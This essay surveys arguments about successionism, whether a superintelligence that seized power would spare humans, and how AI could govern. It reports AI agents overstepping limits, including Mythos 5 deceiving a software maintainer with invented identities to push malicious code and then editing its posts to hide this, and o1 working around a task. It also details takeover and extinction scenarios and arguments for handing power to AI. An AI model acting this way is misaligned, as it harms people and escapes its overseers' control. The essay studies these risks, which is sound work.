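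Barnett argues that people would not necessarily fill the universe with happy beings either. Few people see creating more lives as a goal in itself. Most want to protect wild habitats even though animals suffer in them, and very wealthy people would probably spend most of their money on themselves and their families. AI systems trained largely on human writing would pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Barnett therefore sees no strong reason for a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, to prefer a future under human control.

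If these premises hold, the case for delay has to rest either on attachment to the human species or on concern for the people now alive. Barnett rejects the first as speciesism, which favours a group merely for its species. Someone with that attachment, he says, would postpone a cure for ageing by a century, at the cost of billions of lives, to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Concern for people alive points towards speed if the risk is low enough. His post gives these verdicts:

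| Moral view | Making AI share human preferences | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction or similar is below one in three |

In a discussion of the later essay, Barnett considered a ten-year pause that cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent. He estimated that 680 million people, about 8 per cent of the world's population, would die during the pause, while the lower risk would save an expected 1 per cent. This assumes that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died, even in the first few months, so it overstates how many deaths the pause would cause. The result also depends on how much a pause reduces the risk,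 and his opponent expected each year of pause to cut it by well over a percentage point. On that assumption, the same calculation shows a ten-year pause saving more people in expectation than would die during it.

### The value of an AI civilisation

The most common objection was that Barnett had not shown that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. He replied that nobody had shown the opposite either, and he recommended suspending judgement because an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse.

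Suspending judgement does not make the stakes disappear. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction *f* of a human-led one. Preventing a takeover then saves 1 − *f* of the future's value, and one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of

(1 − *f*) × 10 million years.

If there is an even chance that AI systems would be equally valuable or worth nothing, *f* is 0.5 and the percentage point is worth 5 million years. If *f* is 0.99, it is still worth 100,000 years. But if *f* is 1.01, preventing a takeover makes the future worse. Whether the impersonal view favors preventing a takeover therefore depends on whether *f* is below 1, and nobody knows enough about AI minds to say whether it is.

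This uncertainty may be a reason to wait. A commenter suggested keeping humans in control for now, because they could still create AI successors later if these turned out to be worth having. Barnett objected that this privileges human values. He argued that the current generation will die and be replaced either way, so delay only determines whether its successors are human or artificial.

The two kinds of replacement are not equally reversible, which weakens the objection. Another human generation could still decide to hand over to AI, but people could not take power back from a superintelligence that wanted to keep it. Waiting is valuable, though, only if later generations would choose well. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* was fairly hopeful that they would, because other people who reflect carefully might reach values similar to one's own, and the very rich already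 devote large shares of their wealth to what they call altruism. Which beings exist might also matter much more than how many do, the commenter added. If so, a small group of people who thought hard about the question might do more good than a vast civilisation created without such thought.

### Wanting humanity to continue

Another group of critics said that people want humanity to survive and have no comparable wish for AI descendants. Barnett answered with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens colonise the world. In the other, everyone alive lives through two brutal years, then dies painfully, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and concludes that the survival of humanity is not what they care about most.

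He is probably right about the choice, but it shows only that people would not sacrifice everything for the species. In a better test, everyone would get the same hundred good years either way and choose whether humans or aliens should come next. Most people would surely choose humans, and many might give up some of those years to ensure it.

Critics also rejected the comparison between AI and the next generation. Parents raise their children and share much of their culture with them, and people have obligations to the young through inheritance and long-standing agreements. An AI takeover might preserve much less of what people care about. Barnett replied that future AI systems would not be arbitrary strangers, because human data and training would shape them too.

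Barnett cannot fully separate attachment to the species from concern for people alive, because the wish of people alive for humanity to continue is one of their preference interests. Someone can respect that wish without being a speciesist, just as they can respect a woman's bequest to her family without thinking that family more important than any other. Barnett's argument for speed is much stronger if only people's welfare counts than if everything they want counts.

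Barnett has since rejected the longtermist argument altogether. He says that giving significant weight to each of more than 10²³ possible people makes billions of real people a rounding error, which he calls "a ghastly moral stance". He would reject the argument even if he thought AI more dangerous. His position is consistent, but it removes the main consolation in his earlier argument. Future AI systems are also possible beings, and if their lives carry little weight, they offset almost none of the loss from a takeover that kills everyone.

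### Dividing confidence between the views

Many people find both views partly convincing. A person who is unsure can treat moral theories like uncertain facts. She multiplies the value each theory gives an option by her confidence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord call this the expected moral value approach in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017).

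Weighing moral views by one's confidence in them requires a common unit of value. Greaves and Ord compare four people with a well-being of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. The larger population's average is 25 lower, but its total is 200 higher. Someone equally confident in the average and total views would prefer the larger population, since half of 200 outweighs half of 25. But if she measured averages in units a million times smaller, the loss would become 25 million and she would prefer the smaller population. The impersonal view and the view that only people alive count have a natural common unit, because they agree about how much a better life is worth to someone who already exists.

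With that unit, however, the number of possible people usually determines the result. Greaves and Ord show that as populations grow, the approach increasingly favours whatever maximises total well-being, even for someone with little confidence that total well-being matters. One of their examples is a risky action that benefits people alive but makes extinction more likely. On the figures used above, someone 99 per cent confident that only people alive count would still give up 1,400 years of life for every person alive to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Her remaining 1 per cent of confidence would outweigh the other 99 per cent by a factor of almost a million billion.

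Adding successionism makes her choice even less stable. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that only people alive count, 25 per cent confident in an impersonal view on which a human-led future is best, and 15 per cent confident in one on which an AI civilisation is better by the same amount. She should delay superintelligence. If she were instead 15 per cent confident in the human-led view and 25 per cent confident in the AI view, she should welcome a takeover. Her 60 per cent confidence that only people alive count doesn't affect the decision in either case.

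Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take such results as a reason to reject the approach. Someone unsure which moral theory is right could instead act on the one she finds most likely, but the result depends on how she counts theories. If she is 60 per cent confident in the person-affecting view and 40 per cent in the impersonal one, she favours people alive. If she splits the person-affecting view into a version that covers only people who exist now and one that also covers people who will exist anyway, and gives each 30 per cent, the impersonal view becomes the most likely. She also cannot avoid the influence of population size simply by refusing to add up welfare. Tarsney and Thomas argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many theories that do not simply add up value, including average utilitarianism, behave more like those that do when a large enough population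 exists whatever we choose.

Barnett gives weight to both views but finds the benefits to people alive much clearer than any impersonal reason for delay, so he supports acceleration with adequate safety measures. His position is reasonable for someone who distrusts calculations about the distant future. Expected moral value cannot justify it, however, because a weak argument about 10²³ people can then easily outweigh a strong one about eight billion.

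A decision-maker can sometimes put off choosing between the views, because both favour waiting at first. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people alive do best to wait about a decade, and an impersonal planner who prefers a human-led future would also wait that long. If the risk is already 5 per cent, people alive do better with an early launch at any of the death rates considered earlier, while the same planner would still want to wait for more than a century.

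## Whether a superintelligence with other aims would spare people alive

AI systems with aims their developers never intended might take control and leave some or all people alive. Bostrom's timing models exclude this possibility by treating a failed launch as the death of everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a takeover to kill practically everyone. Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

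### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares gives the basic case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He imagines a superintelligence that is indifferent to people and has aims that more energy and matter would help it achieve. It could burn plants, animals and people for energy. The Sun contains vastly more, but the system could use both sources, as long as each gave more energy than it took to collect. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze and people would die even if the system never touched them.

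People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that watching them would take little energy, since even several superintelligent guards per person would not use much compared with the person's own body.

Christiano finds it more plausible that people would die from climate damage than from a Dyson sphere, because an economy that grew as fast as machines could build it would wreck the climate as a by-product. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, Ryan Greenblatt similarly suggests that AI-run industry might kill people as a side effect, by boiling the oceans or breaking up the biosphere for energy and materials.

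### What it would cost to spare everyone

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is a tiny part of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², and the disc catches π*r*² of it. The Earth's share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

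or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up that fraction of its energy.

A superintelligence could keep people alive with even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growing their food would take far more, since crops capture little of the light that falls on them, but the total would still be a negligible fraction of the Sun's output.

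An AI might lose more from delay than from lost sunlight, because it would have to build more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be about a month rather than a year, and Greenblatt's guess is similar. For an AI that could use the universe's resources for ten billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt estimates that by preserving the Earth, the AI would lose in total less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The fraction might be nearer a trillionth if the AI kept people only as simulations of their brains.

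Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

### Why a low price does not guarantee mercy

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky answers the argument that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman whose fortune is $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would not miss $77, but that gives him no reason to send it to any particular stranger who asks. If he gave away his money at random in sums of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion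 gifts and leave nearly every possible use unfunded.

People could not count on buying the sunlight either. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, but it assumes that both will go on existing. Horses could still work after the car arrived, yet many could not earn the cost of their hay. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to produce much more with $77 of sunlight than people could offer for it.

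A superintelligence with modest aims might leave most of the Sun's energy alone. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems, because an AI that gives up easily cannot solve the hardest and most profitable problems. If one company stopped at a less ambitious system, a competitor would build a more ambitious one. Greenblatt accepts that some AI systems may not pursue rapid growth, but agrees that others would unless the systems reached an agreement or fought to prevent it.

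Christiano accepts that an AI that cared nothing about people could kill them for a very small gain. But he argues that when the gain is so small, even a slight preference for people to live or die would determine whether the AI spared them. For example, an AI that gave a millionth of its concern to keeping people alive would normally give up a billionth of its energy to do so.

### Whether an AI would care a little

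Christiano's evidence that an AI might care slightly about people comes mainly from human behavior. Most people would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment or avoiding the deaths of strangers, and will even go to some trouble to treat fictional characters well. Humans evolved to be considerate without anyone intending it, whereas companies deliberately train AI systems to behave considerately and to imitate human writing. He therefore sees no good reason to be nearly certain that AI systems would lack even a trace of this concern.

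In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares tells a parable in which human travellers meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones say they would kill the travellers for their resources if they were strong enough. When the travellers ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply, "No, that's a you thing." Soares regards such respect as a human value that an AI would acquire only if its developers succeeded in instilling it.

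Christiano accepts that intelligence does not automatically bring concern for others, and objects only to confident claims that a superintelligence will lack it. As Soares summarises his position in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, humans are the only minds of this kind that we have seen, and they care a little about other creatures, so one might start with a 50 per cent chance that the next kind will too. Peculiarities of human evolution could lower this to perhaps 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

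A sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes gave another reason to expect an AI that takes over to have little concern for people. Developers who had managed to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover, so takeovers would tend to involve AI systems whose training had gone badly. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but training that fails to make an AI care about people more than its own aims could still leave it with a weak concern for them. That concern wouldn't prevent a takeover, but it could be enough to make the AI spare a planet afterwards.

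An AI might spare people even if it did not care about them. If it expected to meet aliens, it might keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, in case the aliens would pay for them. Greenblatt also considers "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. An AI might spare humanity because it expected distant civilisations to reward AIs that do so. Soares finds the sale of brain scans plausible but has never been persuaded by the wider theory. Nobody can test either idea at present.

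### Care that people would not want

An AI could care about people in a way that did them no good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the companion site to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature might still rid it of parasites and child-killing mosquitoes if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it. It might also grant every human wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

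Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is more flexible than this. If people tried to help another species and its members hated the result, most people would stop and try something else. They would also give weight to the species' wish to run its own affairs. Soares answered that creatures given great power before they were wise enough to use it could ruin themselves while getting exactly what they asked for. Another commenter noted that anyone worried about this could leave the creatures alone.

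The examples on the companion site describe many ways an AI could care slightly about people and still treat them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer these examples as predictions, and a list of bad outcomes cannot show how likely they are. An AI would need to understand much less about what is good for people to leave them a habitable planet than to try to fulfil their wishes.

Someone can also care about living creatures without caring whether their species continues. One commenter loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. An AI with that attitude towards humans might treat everyone now alive well but let the species die out, despite their wish for humanity to continue.

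Another commenter asked why an AI that was slightly kind would not also be slightly cruel, wishing, for example, to watch its enemies suffer. The commenter thought death might be better than the resulting mixture. Christiano agreed that an AI's preferences about people might conflict badly with what those people wanted. He was disputing only the claim that it would kill them because it did not care about them at all.

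Soares allows that some remnant of humanity might survive in an alien zoo. He says he has thought little about it, because losing the rest of the universe matters much more to him. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares suspects they would change their minds on reflection. But his answer does not help someone who wants to know her own chances of survival, and she would be right to ask for a separate estimate. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly ‘nice’?* (2024), a later forum post that lists this exchange, described the question as unresolved.

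### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt attempts such an estimate. He assumes that AI systems have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He counts a person as dead if an AI remakes their mind without consent or replaces them with a simulation they would not accept. He describes his notes as speculative and quickly written.

He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from a trade. If it did, he thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that the motive would not be enough, because the AI was in a hurry, had rivals or never got round to acting on it. That leaves a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people survive the industrial expansion because of a small motive. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the motive might be large or the AI might not want to expand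 quickly.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Deaths including cases where some survive |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not killed everyone | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

Adding these up, he puts the chance of extinction at roughly 25 per cent. He estimates that in the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die on average, so expected deaths across all cases are about half of everyone alive.

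The sceptical reader gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would have even a small motive to spare people, and thought most of that chance came from aliens. Replacing the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's first step with 12 per cent leaves only about a 10 per cent chance that a small motive would save people from the expansion. The two forecasts differ mainly because of this one number, for which neither forecaster has direct evidence. Greenblatt's range of causes is more useful than his total because it shows that many people could die even if the AI had some regard for them.

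### What this does to P(doom)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a takeover, and that Greenblatt is right about what follows. P(doom) is then 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5) if it means the expected share of people killed, and 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.25) if it means the chance that everyone dies. The chance that humans lose control is still 50 per cent, because any survivors would live under the control of AI systems they could not remove.

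Survivors of a takeover might not get the long lives that make an early launch attractive, because an AI could let people live out their natural lives without curing ageing. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life. With a 50 per cent risk of takeover, the average person would have 700 expected years if a takeover killed everyone, and only 710 if half of people survived it and lived another 40 years. The figure would reach 1,050 if the AI also gave those survivors the new anti-ageing medicine.

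Entering a P(doom) of 25 per cent into Bostrom's launch-now-or-never comparison gives the figure of 1,050, which therefore rests on the unstated assumption that the AI would help people as well as spare them. Providing medicine might take a superintelligence very few resources, but, as with sunlight, that does not show that it would want to provide it.

Greenblatt doubts that moderate changes to his estimates should alter what anyone does. He is right about someone who mainly wants to prevent a takeover, and nearly right about someone who wants to live for centuries, if survivors would get only an ordinary lifespan. He is less right about a parent whose first concern is that her children live to grow up, because for her a takeover that half of people survive is far better than one that kills everyone.

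### How the speed of a takeover matters

Many of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate would happen while AI systems were taking power. A weak system might have to kill large numbers of people, for example with a pandemic, to have a good chance of taking power or to keep it afterwards. A much stronger one might take control with hardly any deaths, and might find human allies useful for a while. If nobody died during the takeover, Greenblatt's figures would imply that about a third of people die rather than half.

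A rapid transition could therefore save lives if the first system to attempt a takeover were already far too powerful for people to stop. But it could also lead to more deaths if companies replaced their models every few months, because a system might have to act while it was still weak or lose its chance. Having many rogue systems would also make it more likely that at least one of them would gain from mass death. A failed attempt could kill millions too, though it would warn the survivors. They might have years to act on that warning in a slow transition, but only weeks before the next attempt in a fast one.

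Competition between AI systems could also give them a much stronger reason not to spare people. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that rules alone would lose almost nothing by taking a few extra days to spare people. But if several systems were at war, those days could decide which one gets most of the universe, so a system might strip the Earth even if it would rather not. Soares doubts that such a war would last long, because he expects one system to gain a decisive advantage. Rival systems might also settle their differences in ways that harm humanity. A commenter compared them to colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still conquered other peoples.

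An AI that valued the next month far more than the distant future would lose a lot by waiting a month for the sake of the climate. But Greenblatt notes that it would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

### What tests of current models can show

The UK AI Security Institute has recorded how some recent models treat people who are an obstacle to their goals. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

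In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

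The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. A faulty prompt also led some of them to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, although others misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

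The incident supports Yudkowsky's claim that companies are building persistent systems. His example was OpenAI's 2024 model o1. When a program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, o1 found another way in and launched a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Mythos 5 was similarly persistent when the obstacle was a person. Its training had not given it enough regard for strangers to stop it reliably, although the investigators found no unauthorised action in the other 112 runs.

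The agents' deceit is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would spare people. They deceived strangers when they thought they couldn't finish the task otherwise, but a victorious superintelligence could spare everyone and give up perhaps a billionth of what it wanted. Similarly, a salesman who lies to a customer to win a contract may still pay a dollar to save the customer's life.

Good behaviour in a test would not settle whether a superintelligence would spare people. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts kindly 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent kind. Its aims may lead to kind behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it can reshape the world. Researchers could give a model many chances to help a stranger when doing so would slightly set back its task, which would be closer to the choice of whether to spare people. Even if the model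 helped every time, they would learn only how it behaves while people can still retrain it or switch it off.

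## Which outcomes would preserve the interests of people alive

An AI that spared everyone could still leave them poor, confined or unable to change anything. Five questions help in judging how well an outcome would serve the people alive when superintelligence arrives:

1. Survival and health: do people stay alive, and can they get the new medicine?
2. Material security: do they have enough to live on, year after year?
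3. Control over one's own life: can a person choose where to live, how to spend her time and which treatments to refuse?
4. A say in collective decisions: can people help to make the rules and remove those in charge?
5. Attachments: do the things people care about continue, such as their families, languages, religions and landscapes, and humanity itself?

The first two questions are about welfare and the last two are mostly about preferences. Control over one's own life matters for both, since most people want it and live worse without it. The answers also have to stay good for as long as people live, which could be centuries.

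The table gives answers for eight outcomes, on the assumption that each works as the people behind it intend.

| Outcome | Survival and health | Material security | Own life | Collective say | Attachments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a share of the gains | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not guaranteed | The cheap ones |
| The main powers strike a deal that benefits all | Yes | Yes | Depends on the deal | Mainly the negotiators | Depends on the deal |
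| Existing property rights continue | For those who can pay | For owners | For owners | Weak | For those who can pay |
| AI expands into space and leaves Earth to humans | Yes, with access to medicine | Yes | Yes | On Earth only | Yes |
| AI does what people would want if they knew more | Yes | Yes | If their better-informed selves want it | Indirect | Some |
| AI governs in people's interests | Yes | Yes | Probably | Weak or none | Probably |
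| AI obeys a few people | If they allow it | If they allow it | If they allow it | No | If they allow it |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | As now | As now | As now | As now | Yes |

### A share for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Launching a superintelligence would expose her to the same risk as everyone else, so they think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if the launch goes well. They call this universal benefit, and extend it to everyone alive at the transition and anyone else the transition could harm. Compensation for the risk has to come from the good outcomes, because people killed in a catastrophe can't be compensated.

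Suppose a woman can expect to live another 65 years, and the launch of a superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing her. Her life expectancy stays the same if a successful launch gives her about 72 years (65 / 0.9), only seven more than she had before. The new medicine could give her centuries. Sharing the benefits with everyone would answer her complaint that she ran a risk for other people's profit, but not her complaint that nobody asked for her consent.

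Bostrom and colleagues also want the future to have what they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Many things people want would cost a tiny fraction of a superintelligent economy's output, and hardly anyone objects to them except because of the cost. These include a basic income for everyone, community projects, help for wild animals and things of purely sentimental value. If a state were so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1 per cent or 10, but it would matter enormously if it gave nothing. In such a world, they argue, avoiding a complete lack of generosity matters more than raising the average level.

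By one estimate, 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. If output instead grew a thousandfold, the population stayed the same and everyone got an equal share of 1 per cent of output, each person would receive 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times today's average income. Using the estimate's 2017 average of about $11,000, that would be $110,000 a year.

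Who owns the other 99 per cent also matters. If one person in a million owned all of it, each owner would have about 99 million times the income of a non-owner. Non-owners would be materially secure, but they could not outbid the owners for anything scarce, such as a house by the sea, and would struggle to match the owners' influence over an election.

Someone also has to make the owners keep paying, and people whose work and military service nobody needs any longer could not do it. Giving up the 1 per cent would hardly affect the owners, but they would face no penalty for keeping it. Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to secure magnanimity. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or a single extremely powerful actor could be magnanimous. Spreading influence looks safer, provided that people obtain it early, because a single actor would leave everyone dependent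 on its goodwill. For example, governments could give every citizen voting shares in AI companies while citizens can still strike and vote governments out. The shares would protect people only as long as someone enforced company law.

Continuity, the third requirement, is partly meant to keep enough order for people to make such bargains. It also limits concentration, in which fewer people hold wealth and power, and permutation, in which different people hold them, as when a nurse and a billionaire swap fortunes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. They take this as a reason to guarantee everyone some minimum of power, perhaps through inalienable rights.

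Continuity conflicts with another of their aims, because they think governments may need to change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than treaties allow. A government with that power could use it to abolish people's rights as well as to protect them. Their paper sets out what a good policy should achieve and leaves the policy itself to later work.

### Deals and property rights

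Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes a future he calls "Paretotopia," in which AI makes such large gains possible that rival powers all do better by cooperating than by fighting over who gets the most. The name refers to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

A simple calculation, not his own, shows why this might work. Suppose two powers each have half of the world's output, which is about to grow a thousandfold, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. If they share, each becomes 1,000 times richer, or about ten doublings. A power that seized everything would become 2,000 times richer, or about eleven doublings. It would risk ten doublings to gain one more, so the attempt is not worth the risk if the chance of ending up no richer than today is more than about 9 per cent.

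This reasoning works for wealth, since both countries can become a thousand times richer, but not for things only one side can have, such as the stronger army. A government that fears attack may try to seize everything even if it has no use for the extra wealth.

Drexler wants broad gains, but the Pareto standard by itself is very weak. A deal that made two governments a thousand times richer and everyone else 1 per cent richer would meet it, because nobody would be worse off. People who took no part in the negotiations would depend on a participant to protect their interests.

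Another approach keeps existing property rights and lets people live off their investments as AI takes over the work. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that keeps pace with a thousandfold rise in output would end up with $10 million, while someone who has only wages would be left with nothing once AI takes their job. Even careful savers could miss the gains. Bostrom and colleagues point out that ordinary investors cannot buy shares in many private companies and secretive start-ups. Much of the growth might be over by the time the winners were obvious.

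Supporters of using property rights to protect people can argue that AI systems would need secure property to trade with one another, and would respect human owners because seizing their property would set a dangerous precedent. But European settlers enforced contracts among themselves while breaking treaties with the peoples whose land they took. AI systems might similarly trade through institutions too fast or complicated for humans to use, and decide separately whether to honor human claims.

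### An Earth reserved for humans

AI systems could also take the rest of the solar system and leave Earth to humans. They would give up very little sunlight, and people could keep their countries, farms and festivals. Of all the outcomes that involve superintelligence, this one preserves the most of what people already have, but it would be difficult to maintain.

At first, AI systems could expand without touching Earth because so much energy elsewhere is unused. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence. If energy use kept pace, the AI economy would need the Sun's entire output after 44 years at the slower rate, or in under four years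 at the faster one. Earth would then be one of the few nearby resources not yet in industrial use.

Competition would also favour the AI systems least inclined to leave the reserve alone. Suppose that 99 per cent of the AI economy respects the reserve and doubles every twelve months, while the other 1 per cent puts growth first and doubles every nine. After about 20 years the two parts would be the same size. The faster part could threaten the reserve without hating humans, just by continuing to take whatever helped it grow, and each generation of its systems could care slightly less about an old promise. People might have to alter their minds and bodies drastically to compete, and those who refused could die out within a normal lifetime.

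Superintelligent systems would probably foresee this danger, and those that valued the reserve could agree to protect it while they were still in the majority. They would have to act early, because many generations of AI might pass within a few years. They would also need an enforcer stronger than any group that might break the agreement, and people on Earth would depend on that enforcer for as long as they lived.

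Some people who accept that the danger is serious still prefer to deal with problems as they arise. Someone who saw a steam engine pump water out of a mine in 1712 might have imagined steamships, but could not have written lasting rules for aircraft or nuclear weapons. An enforcer designed today might be just as badly suited to the future, and much harder to replace. This is a strong objection to settling everything now, but people in 1712 did not face competitors that could double in number every year.

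### Acting on what people would want

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for superintelligence that he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these wishes agreed and mostly hold back where they conflicted. It would include the wishes of everyone alive and give its programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's.

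Suppose a woman objects to a dam because she wrongly thinks it will flood her village. The AI would predict that she would drop her objection if she knew the facts, and could build the dam if nobody else had a good reason to object. If she objects because she loves the valley, more information would probably not change her mind, and there would be no shared wish for the AI to act on.

Giving people what they would want if they knew more works better for correcting mistakes than for respecting deep commitments. A farmer might want his religion to outlive him, while an AI predicts that he would lose his faith if he understood the world better. If the AI acted on the wishes it predicts he would then have, it could let the religion die out while he still prays every day. That might satisfy a hypothetical, better-informed version of him at the expense of what he cares about now.

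A good reply is that most people, on reflection, might want others to live by the beliefs they actually hold. The AI would then leave the farmer and his church alone. It might even conclude that humanity wants to govern itself, and hand power back. But people could not check the AI's predictions about what they would want, because it would be relying on knowledge and reasoning beyond theirs. If it told them that their wiser selves disagreed, they could not appeal.

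### Rule by a few people

A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted might serve nobody else. If a president and his advisers or the heads of a company controlled it, they could take over without killing anyone.

Scott Alexander argues in *Against Against Handover*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that dividing command of the armed forces will not be enough to stop a few people from taking power once AI has replaced workers and soldiers. If orders to an AI army need the approval of the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those few people can conspire to share power. A rule that 51 per cent of voters must approve each order with private digital keys would be harder to get round, but he doubts anyone will adopt it.

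He adds that defenders of freedom would have to win every time, because a single loss to a dictator would be permanent. Longer lives make this problem much worse. If the chance of a permanent coup were 1 per cent a year, freedom would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, but less than one chance in a million of lasting the 1,400 years in Bostrom's models. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have about a 25 per cent chance of lasting 1,400 years.

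A dictator could also make life worse than death. To add this outcome to the simplest of those models, let *x* again be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and *y* the chance that it puts them under a cruel ruler who keeps them alive for 1,400 years. Let *s* measure how bad each of those years is, so that at *s* = 1 a year of cruelty cancels out one good year. Launching now beats never launching if

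(1 − *x* − *y*) × 1,400 − *y* × *s* × 1,400 > 40,

which simplifies to *x* + (1 + *s*)*y* < 0.97.

When *s* is 1, each percentage point of risk from cruel rule counts as much as two points of extinction risk. When *s* is 10, it counts as much as eleven, so even a launch that could not kill anyone would be a bad bet if the chance of cruel rule were above about 9 per cent. If life under the ruler were still worth living, *s* would be negative, and the outcome would be better than death but worse than freedom.

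It is hard to know which case is more likely. A ruler who already had everything would gain little by hurting people, and might neglect most of them or give them what the ruler could easily spare. Past dictators have been cruellest to opponents and minorities they hated, but those victims could hope to outlive the dictator. A ruler with superintelligence could live as long as the victims and prevent them from ending their own lives, so a small chance of cruelty could be worse than a much larger chance of death.

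### Letting AI govern

Alexander would make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. This is already a form of handover, which means deliberately giving AI systems the final say over important decisions. He distinguishes handover from successionism because handover is meant to serve human interests. In his liberal view, the state is a service provider, and if machines can collect rubbish better than people, they might also make better laws.

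He calls this first proposal "Kemalist AI". The name recalls the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. The comparison also shows the danger, because that army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army loyal to democracy would have to decide when an elected government had stopped being democratic, and nobody could overrule its decision.

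He next proposes letting AI systems run for office. He asks readers to imagine that a perfectly aligned Claude 10 stands for president in 2028. It cannot lie, has no wants of its own and agrees with them more than any human candidate does. He thinks many people would be right to vote for it. He may be right, but his example assumes voters already know that the AI is perfectly aligned, which is what they would most need to find out. Being able to vote the AI out after four years would reduce the harm from a mistake, as long as whoever commanded the army respected the result.

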